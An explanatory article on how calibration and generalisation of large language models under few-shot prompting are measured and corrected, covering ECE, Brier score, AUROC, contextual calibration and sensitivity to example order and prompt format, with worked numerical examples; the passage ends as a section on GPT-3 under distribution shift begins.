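# Calibration and generalisation of large language models under few-shot prompting

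## What calibration and generalisation mean for a prompted model, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. In few-shot prompting, the user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, adds an unsolved case, and lets the model continue. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change. How far anyone can rely on the answers depends largely on calibration and generalisation. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Generalisation is how well performance holds up on inputs and tasks unlike the examples.

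Generalisation is harder to judge for a prompted language model than for an ordinary classifier, because the classifier's training set is known, while the language model has trained on a vast and mostly undisclosed body of text. Calibration is also harder to judge, because the language model outputs text rather than one probability per class.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews. A three-shot prompt, one with three solved examples, might look like this:

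```
Review: The jokes land and the cast is superb.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of my life I will not get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I have already booked to see it again.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The ending felt rushed.
Sentiment:
```

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Since the prompt repeats one pattern three times, nearly all the probability for the next token falls on two words. For example, "negative" might get 0.63 and "positive" 0.27, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.10. The software then picks the most likely token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, write such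 a prompt as a sequence $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, y_{n-1}, x_n$ of inputs and answers, and the model supplies the missing $y_n$. Adapting to a task from the prompt alone is usually called in-context learning.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues compared few-shot prompts with one-shot prompts, which contain one example, and zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction. They distinguished all three from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples. For each test question, they randomly drew as many examples from the task's training set as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, usually 10 to 100. Accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2%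 with many. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with many. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of those questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3 without examples. They left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples or recognised tasks from its training.

Answers of several tokens need an adjustment before their probabilities are compared. On multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues computed the likelihood of each option as a continuation of the prompt and, for most tasks, compared the likelihood per token so that long options were not penalised for their length. On three datasets they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", to correct for phrases that are likely in any context. Such choices affect which answer is selected and any confidence computed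 from the same probabilities.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a particular answer is correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration*, distinguish it from uncertainty, the spread of a model's belief over all possible answers. A confidence helps a user decide whether to accept "negative" for the last review, while an uncertainty is more useful for deciding whether to send the review to a person. Researchers obtain confidences in four main ways.

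| Method | Where the number comes from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities; one run |
| Self-consistency | The share of repeated samples that give the same answer | Text only; many runs |
| Stated confidence | A figure or phrase the model writes when asked | Text only; one or two runs |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when a second prompt asks whether the answer is right | Token probabilities; a second run |

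Token probability can give more than one confidence, even for the film-review prompt. The confidence in "negative" is 0.63 if one uses the raw probability, or 0.70 if one discards the stray tokens and rescales the two labels to sum to one. Free text is harder because one answer can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both right but split the probability between them. The probability of a string is then a poor guide to the probability that its content is true.

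Self-consistency avoids this if a person or program groups the answers by meaning. Ten runs of the review prompt with random sampling might give "negative" seven times, for a confidence of 0.7. Four runs allow only the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a finer scale requires more runs. A model can also repeat the same mistake in all ten runs. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness and describes checks across different models, which often make different mistakes.

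To get a model's stated confidence, the user asks for it. The request can come after the answer or before it, as in *Position* (2026), where the model estimates its chance of success on a question it has yet to attempt. *Position* also cites a growing body of work in which modern models are often systematically overconfident. P(True), the method of Kadavath and colleagues, uses a second prompt that shows the original question with a proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token for (A). This second prompt can include its own solved examples. The model normally cannot distinguish its own proposed answers from someone else's.

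The methods a researcher can use to estimate a model's confidence depend on how much access they have to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 such methods, of which only 11 worked from text alone and 16 needed the model's internal values. Some commercial providers return the logarithms of token probabilities (log-probabilities), but most do not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that they were available at 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns them only for the twenty most likely tokens, OpenAI does not return them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned them.

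Developers' reports complicate that picture a little. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained log-probabilities from both models by switching their reasoning off, but stopped receiving them after also requesting output in a fixed format. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message that other GPT-5 models can be expected to return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returning no log-probabilities, although 2.5 Flash had done so. These are single users' experiences, but they are consistent with *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which notes that frontier commercial interfaces often withhold the necessary values. As a result, studies of token probability lean towards models with public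 weights, while studies of the strongest commercial models often have to use sampling or stated confidence. A calibration figure from one method is a poor guide to the results of the others, even for the same model.

### Calibration and its measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

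$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is right. This fraction is taken over a population of questions, so calibration depends on the population as well as the model, and a model can be well calibrated on film reviews and poorly calibrated on legal questions. A prompted model's calibration also depends on the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew fresh examples for each test question and averaged over ten repetitions, so their figures describe typical prompts, and any single prompt may do better or worse.

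The definition covers only the answer the model chose. A stricter version, canonical calibration, also requires the probabilities of all rejected options to match their frequencies. Most work on language models uses the weaker condition.

Several papers on few-shot prompting use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean shifting a model's preference for certain labels so that it gets more answers right, and Zhang and colleagues point out this conflict in terminology. "Label-bias correction" is a clearer name for that adjustment, which aims to improve accuracy and can succeed even when the model's confidence still differs greatly from its accuracy. Hu and colleagues also distinguish the calibration level, a property of a set of confidences, from the calibration method, a procedure that changes them. "Recalibration" is a plainer word for the procedure.

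No finite test can check the definition directly, since few answers share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and compare, within each bin $b$ of $n_b$ answers, the accuracy with the average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

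A score of zero means perfect calibration. A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The model is calibrated where points fall on the diagonal, overconfident where they fall below it, and underconfident where they fall above it. Unlike a single score, the diagram shows at which confidence levels the model is miscalibrated. However, Guo and colleagues warn that it does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap from the diagonal may rest on only a few answers. A histogram of the confidences next to the diagram supplies those counts.

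The Brier score needs no bins. With $c_i$ the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the stated confidence is $c$, the expected score is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest at $c = p$. Confidence that is too high or too low therefore makes the expected score worse. A forecaster also scores better by telling likely successes from likely failures, which is called discrimination.

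Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Despite the name it has a simple meaning: take one right and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} \; \sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr),$$

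where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences counts, so halving every one of them would ruin the calibration and leave the AUROC where it was. The formula that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, print omits the half-point for ties. That is harmless when confidences are finely graded and serious when a model uses only a few round figures, as stated confidences tend to.

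### A hundred answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group and 26 of the second right, so its overall accuracy is 71%.

The first group has an accuracy of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.9, and the second has an accuracy of 0.65 and a confidence of 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. In the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.81 each, while the 26 right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 14 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 21.8, or 0.218 per answer. The AUROC compares all 71 × 29 = 2,059 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 630 pairs, and 1,039 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56. If ties counted as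 zero, it would be 0.31, which looks worse than guessing only because of how the formula treats ties.

A low ECE does not by itself make confidence useful. A forecaster who assigns a confidence of 0.71 to every answer has an ECE of 0, because confidence equals accuracy in the only occupied bin. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, which is better than the model's. But the AUROC is 0.5, so the confidence scores do not help in deciding which answers to check.

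Confidence scores are often used for selective prediction, in which the system keeps answers above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person or a better tool. With a threshold of 0.9, the model in the example answers 60% of the questions at 75% accuracy, instead of all of them at 71%. The gain is small, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.56. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold beforehand, because a user who sets it at 0.9 and expects 90% of the accepted answers to be right will find that only 75% are.

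Temperature scaling, the best-known form of recalibration, tries to repair such a mismatch. It divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$ and $\hat{q}$ is the new confidence. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities but keeps the same option most likely, so accuracy cannot change. If the 100 questions each had two options, a temperature of 2, close to the value obtained by fitting to these answers, would lower 0.9 to 0.75, which matches that group's accuracy. It would also lower 0.6 to 0.55, further from the second group's accuracy than before. A single temperature cannot lower the first group's confidence and raise the second's. Replacing each confidence with its group's actual accuracy would correct both.

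| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| Constant: 0.71 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| After temperature 2: 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.207 | 0.56 |
| Set to group accuracy: 0.75 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.56 |

Even after perfect recalibration, the model's Brier score would be only about 0.002 better than that of a forecaster that always gives the same probability. The model's confidences contain very little information about which answers are wrong, and rescaling them without changing their order cannot add any.

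Temperature scaling worked much better on the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested. For one network on the CIFAR-100 dataset, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the method needs held-out labelled data from the same distribution as the test questions. That requirement is awkward for few-shot prompting, which is attractive because it works when the user has only a few labelled examples.

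ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. If both groups in the example fell into one wide bin, average confidence would be 0.78 against an accuracy of 0.71, and the ECE would drop from 0.11 to 0.07 because the model's underconfidence on the 40 answers would cancel part of its overconfidence on the 60. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their values are not strictly comparable. One safeguard is to use several measures, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) did by repeating its analysis with other variants of ECE and with the Brier score.

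Small samples inflate ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model with all its confidences near 0.7 is tested on 100 answers in ten bins of ten, the average gap per bin will be about 0.11 by chance alone. Its ECE will therefore also be about 0.11, as high as that of the flawed model above. With 1,000 answers per bin, chance contributes only about 0.01. The bins in the worked example are larger than ten, and the gap of 0.15 on 60 answers is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The gap of 0.05 on 40 answers could easily be due to chance.

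### The generalisation gap and what can change

Generalisation has a simpler measure. The generalisation gap is accuracy on data like the examples minus accuracy on shifted data, meaning data that differ from the examples in some respect:

$$\mathrm{gap} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{like the examples}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}$$

The gap is informative only alongside the two accuracies, because a model can have a small gap and still perform poorly. A model that scores 54% on familiar yes/no questions and 52% on shifted ones has a gap of two points but is barely better than chance. Another that scores 94% and 84% has a gap of ten points but is far more accurate on both sets.

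Accuracy may have dropped because the shifted questions are harder. Prompting the model with examples from the shifted data would test this. If accuracy stays at 84%, the original examples did not cause the drop.

A test that differs from the three reviews in the prompt may still be familiar to the model, because the far larger training text may include it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in. A small gap between results on tests that resemble the examples and tests that don't can therefore reflect memory.

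The term "shift" covers several different changes, which the film-review prompt can illustrate. In one kind, only the inputs change, as when the examples in the prompt are film reviews and the test items are kettle reviews. The labels keep their meaning, but the evidence for them looks different (for example, "it leaks" marks a kettle review as negative). This is the classic kind of distribution shift, and the gap defined above suits it well.

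The prompt can also change while the question stays the same, as when someone rewrites "Sentiment" as "Verdict" or puts the negative example last. The right answer does not change, so any change in the model's answer is due only to the prompt's form. No version of the prompt is the natural reference, so the spread of accuracy over many wordings or orders describes this sensitivity better than a single gap in accuracy. GPT-3's predictions already depended on the order of its examples.

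The label set can also change. The task may replace "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad" or with A and B, or it may add "neutral". New names test whether the model follows the pairing in the prompt or relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. Adding a third label lowers the accuracy of guessing from 50% to 33%, so comparing raw accuracies is misleading. Kadavath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On that scale, 80% with two labels and 73% with three are both about 0.6.

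Finally, the task may change, as when the examples in the prompt label the sentiment of film reviews but the model is tested on whether the reviewer saw the film in a cinema. The examples no longer demonstrate the rule, so success depends on what the model can carry over from them or already knows. Real tests often combine these changes. Moving from the sentiment of film reviews to sorting news articles into four topics changes the inputs, labels and task at once, so a fall in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of them.

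### Why neither property implies the other

Engineers count both calibration and generalisation as part of reliability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as performing intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, particularly under distribution shift. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness and predictability as separate parts of it. A model that generalises continues to perform well when conditions change, while calibrated, discriminating confidence helps identify when an error is likely. Developers publish far more on accuracy than on confidence. Hu and colleagues found no calibration metric in any of the technical reports they examined for major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6.

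A model can be well calibrated without generalising well, and vice versa. Suppose one model is right on 90% of film reviews and 50% of kettle reviews, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5. It generalises poorly but is calibrated on both, so users can tell from its confidence when not to rely on it. A second model is right on 80% of each and always 99% confident. It generalises perfectly, but its confidence is 19 percentage points too high on both.

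Calibration and generalisation interact when a shift in the data lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged. If a model with 90% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.9 drops to 70% accuracy at the same confidence, its ECE on the new data is at least 0.20, however well calibrated it was on the old data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Several answers were sampled per question, and confidence was measured as the average stated in the samples that agreed with the majority answer. Before any correction, the ECE was 17.6% on in-distribution questions and 30.5% on out-of-distribution ones, so measuring only the in-distribution questions would have missed nearly half of the calibration error on the others. The comparison did not vary few-shot examples, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty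 as well as in kind.

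## GPT-3 in 2021: predictions that depended on the order of the examples

Early tests of GPT-3 found that prompts that look interchangeable can produce very different results. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested versions of GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. On six text classification datasets, the models labelled the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the topics of news stories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia), and the kind of answer a question calls for (TREC), and judged whether one statement follows from another (RTE and CB). In the remaining tasks, they completed facts such as "Obama was born in" (LAMA) or copied a detail, such as an airline or a film director, out of a sentence.

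Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders, and repeated this with ten different sets of four. Depending on the order, accuracy could be 54.3%, barely above chance, or 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Even with just two reviews, one pair gave 88.5% accuracy when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

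The choice of examples and the prompt format each mattered about as much as the order of the examples. The team wrote 15 formats for the review task, including questions and answers, dialogue, imitation web pages and other names for the labels. Some formats did better than others on average, but accuracy still varied widely with the choice of examples. Longer prompts and larger models did not reliably reduce this variation. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples. With four examples from AG News, the 175-billion-parameter model averaged 61.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points across five sets of examples.

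### Three biases behind the swings

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to predict the labels that appear most often in the prompt. When the prompt held a single example, the model frequently repeated its label, which helps explain why the smallest GPT-3's accuracy on DBPedia fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. On LAMA, which tests factual recall, 50.2% of that model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although the right answer was one of those four only 24.7% of the time.

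Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can occur even when most of the examples have a different label. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of GPT-3's predictions were negative.

Common token bias arises because some words are much more frequent than others in the training text. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 chose the label "book" on DBPedia eleven times as often as "artist", although the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Across the 14 labels, how often the model chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label's name is in written text.

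Each of these biases corresponds to a choice the prompt's author makes. The choice of examples determines how often each label appears, their order determines which label comes last, and the format can change the words used as labels.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the biases typically just shifted the model's probabilities in one direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, but it usually gave positive reviews a higher one still, so the errors came from the 0.5 threshold for accepting "positive". Raising the threshold to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, but finding that value required extra labelled data.

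### The correction with "N/A"

The remedy in *Calibrate Before Use* estimates the shift without any further labels:

1. Keep the format, the examples and their order, and replace the test input with a string that carries no information about the answer, such as "N/A".
2. Read off the probability of each label, and rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one. An unbiased model would score all labels equally.
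3. For each real input, divide every label's probability by the probability the same label received for "N/A", and choose the label with the largest result.

If $C$ stands for the format and examples, and $x$ for the input, the chosen label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}.$$

Suppose "N/A" gives 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a review gives 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative.

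| Label | Review | "N/A" | Review divided by "N/A" | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Negative | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The answer changes from positive to negative. The model originally gave the review a higher probability of being positive than negative, but a lower probability of being positive than it gave a string with no content. With two labels, the division is equivalent to raising the threshold, so a review now needs an original probability above 0.7 to count as positive.

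No filler is perfectly neutral, and the choice of filler affected accuracy. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the filler, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a random string of letters. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. When an answer had several tokens, they corrected only the probabilities for the first one.

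The gains were often large, as these average accuracies (in %) show:

| Task | Model | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| AG News | GPT-3 175B | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| DBPedia | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| RTE | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| LAMA | GPT-3 175B | 4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
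| CB | GPT-2 1.5B | 0 | 44.6 | 17.9 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the correction improved accuracy by up to 30 points, although their own table shows a gain of nearly 38 on DBPedia. The correction also made accuracy steadier. On AG News with four examples, the largest model's standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. That model had little to gain on film reviews, where it was already right about 95% of the time, and its accuracy on RTE and LAMA barely changed either. The correction can also lower accuracy, as it did on CB, where GPT-2 ended up far below the 33% that guessing among three labels would give.

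### Why this need not make confidence match accuracy

Zhao and colleagues named their method "contextual calibration", by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale before use. The method corrects label bias, and they noted that its goal differs from aligning confidence with accuracy. None of its three steps measures how often the model is right.

If a model assigns each label a probability of exactly 0.5 for the input "N/A", the correction leaves every probability unchanged, even if the model is 99% confident throughout and right only 80% of the time. When the probabilities for "N/A" are 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", as above, the correction lowers a probability of 0.99 for "positive" to 0.977 and raises a probability of 0.99 for "negative" to 0.996. If both kinds of answer are right 80% of the time, the model remains badly overconfident in its "positive" answers and becomes slightly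 more overconfident in its "negative" ones.

With two labels, the "N/A" correction adds a constant to the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, of every prediction. This can change which label is predicted, but it cannot move both high and low probabilities towards 0.5. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so it can make both less extreme without changing which label is predicted.

### What the later corrections repair

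Most of the later methods keep the division and replace the estimate underneath it. "N/A" is a poor stand-in for a typical input if the vocabulary of the subject itself favours a label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, therefore built the filler from the task's own words. Their domain-context calibration draws random words from the unlabelled test texts until the string is as long as an average text, and averages the label probabilities over $M$ such strings:

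$$\bar{p}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C).$$

The jumbled words have no grammatical meaning but keep the flavour of the domain, so the estimate includes any pull that the domain exerts.

In *Batch Calibration* (2023), Zhou, Wan and colleagues estimate the bias from the model's predictions on a batch of real inputs rather than on artificial text. They tested the method on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reported better results than earlier corrections on more than ten tasks. The method needs many inputs at once. It also works less well when one label is much more common in the batch, because if 70% of the reviews really are positive, an average predicted probability of 0.7 for "positive" is not a sign of bias.

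The subject matter of the examples can also affect the model's answer. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave the open model GPT-J a news item about video games, whose correct label was "technology". The model answered "business" when the examples mostly touched on business, and "sports" when they leaned towards sport. Both prompts contained the same labels in the same order, so neither majority label bias nor recency bias can explain the difference.

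Jang and colleagues' in-context calibration uses the examples in the prompt to measure this pull. It removes each example in turn and records the label probabilities the model gives it based on the others, once with the example intact and once with its words shuffled. It then averages these probabilities and divides the model's label probabilities for a new input by the average. The researchers tested it on OPT, GPT and Llama 2 models of 2.7 to 20 billion parameters, using 27 datasets and eight examples per prompt. For Llama 2 with the ordinary labels, the method raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 23%.

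*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) later measured how the same correction affects confidence, using Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct on eight tasks with randomly chosen examples. The correction raised the average expected calibration error from 25.7% to 27.8%. The test covered only one model, but the result is what one would expect of a method designed to improve the choice of label rather than the confidence in it.

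All of these methods work most naturally with one-token labels. The probability of a longer label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that the usual remedy, taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, creates a new bias. Suppose "Health" has a probability of 0.30, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.98 and 0.99. The product for the longer label is 0.19, so the model predicts "Health". The geometric mean is 0.58, which changes the prediction to "Business & Finance", mainly because the label's last two tokens are easy to predict after the first.

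Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's normalised contextual calibration takes the geometric mean first and then divides by the geometric mean for content-free inputs. If those inputs give 0.20 for "Health" and 0.55 for "Business & Finance", the final scores are 1.5 and 1.05, and "Health" wins again. The order of operations matters because a long label has a tiny raw probability for "N/A", and dividing by it can make even an absurd label win. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed this by adding the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* to a list of sentiment labels. The older correction, extended to whole labels, gave the added label a probability of 0.99, while normalised contextual calibration gave 0.81 to the correct label, "very positive".

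Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-J on eight datasets with five examples per prompt. For the smaller Llama, the average F1 score was 54.2 with raw probabilities, 54.7 with length normalisation alone, 15.4 with the older correction and 63.5 with the new one. Adding length normalisation raised the score from 17.7 to 65.6 for the domain-context correction and from 22.2 to 65.9 for the batch correction, so most of the earlier failure came from label length. On AG News and SST-5, a five-label sentiment task, the new method scored lower than raw probabilities. Five examples cover every label in those two datasets, and the researchers suggest that the model then needs no further adjustment.

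The same experiments show that a correction can improve accuracy with little effect on calibration. Compared with length normalisation alone, the new correction raised F1 by almost nine points but reduced expected calibration error only from 0.135 to 0.133. The older correction had an expected calibration error of 0.635.

### Order and format after Zhao and colleagues

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) looked in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* for orders that would work well in general, and found none. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. One order gave the largest GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7% and the next largest 51.6%. When they ranked all 24 orders of four film reviews by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The "N/A" correction raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely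 between orders.

Lu and colleagues noticed that most of the bad orders produced very unbalanced predictions, with nearly every input getting the same label. They used this to choose an order without labelled data. The model generates a pool of new inputs and labels the pool using each candidate order. The method then picks the order whose predictions have the highest entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the share of the pool that receives label $v$. Entropy is highest when the labels are evenly spread, so the method suits tasks where the true labels are roughly balanced. Across eleven datasets, it improved accuracy by a relative 13%.

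Formatting was at least as troublesome. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details that did not affect meaning, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format suited one model only weakly predicted how well it suited another, so comparing models in a single format can favour one by accident.

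Newer models vary less with order, at least on average. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points when the same examples were reordered and 2.3 when they were replaced. On AG News, Lu and colleagues reported standard deviations ranging from 11.9 points for the smallest GPT-2 to 1.7 for the largest GPT-3, while the newer models averaged 2.7. The two experiments used different numbers of examples, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement seems to be among small models.

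Part of a two-point spread on 500 test questions is chance. If two equally good orders have a tenth of the questions that only one of them gets right, each order's measured accuracy will scatter by about a point. The rest of the spread appears to be real, because the order that did best on a separate set of labelled questions did nearly as well on the test set as the best order there. Li and colleagues found that about 250 labelled questions were enough to pick such an order. However, the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

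### One example steadies the wording

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how prompt changes affect the internal workings of 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families. They split a model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together contribute the sense of "beginner". They then changed only the letter case or separators in the surrounding template and measured how much the main contributions changed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so the contributions changed a great deal even under trivial edits, often when the final answer stayed the same.

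Qin and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt lowered this sensitivity in every model they tested this way. For most models, the first example produced the largest drop. A single example may be enough to establish the task, so that the template's details matter less. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were also less sensitive. The findings held for paraphrased prompts and open-ended tasks.

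The measure tracks how often a model gives the same answer across templates, regardless of whether that answer is correct. GPT-3's accuracy on DBPedia was lower with one example in the prompt than with none. A model that repeated that example's label under every template would score perfectly on this measure but get most answers wrong.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning and tested them on Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models of at most 4 billion parameters. The template typically influenced the models' raw scores more than the question did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the internal representations of two equivalent prompts started almost identical and moved further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the representations to coincide at a chosen layer reduced the sensitivity, which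 is better evidence of causation than the divergence alone.

Even so, there may be no single best wording. Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied four models from two families and attributed 54% of the variability on individual test items to the interaction between the wording and the item. For example, a model might classify only the first of two reviews correctly with one wording, and only the second with another. Its accuracy would be 50% with both, so comparing accuracies would show no sensitivity to wording. Choosing the wording with the highest average accuracy cannot remove this kind of variation. Sadrieh instead trained models on several wordings of each task at once and resolved conflicts between the weight changes each wording produced. When all of a model's weights were trained, this nearly halved the variance on individual items with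 little loss of accuracy.

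## GPT-3 tested on data unlike its examples

In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) took the examples from one dataset and the test questions from another, whereas the experiments on order and wording varied the prompt and kept the test questions the same. The study covered four facets of reliability: generalisation, social bias, calibration and factuality. On calibration, GPT-3 also did better than a smaller fine-tuned model.

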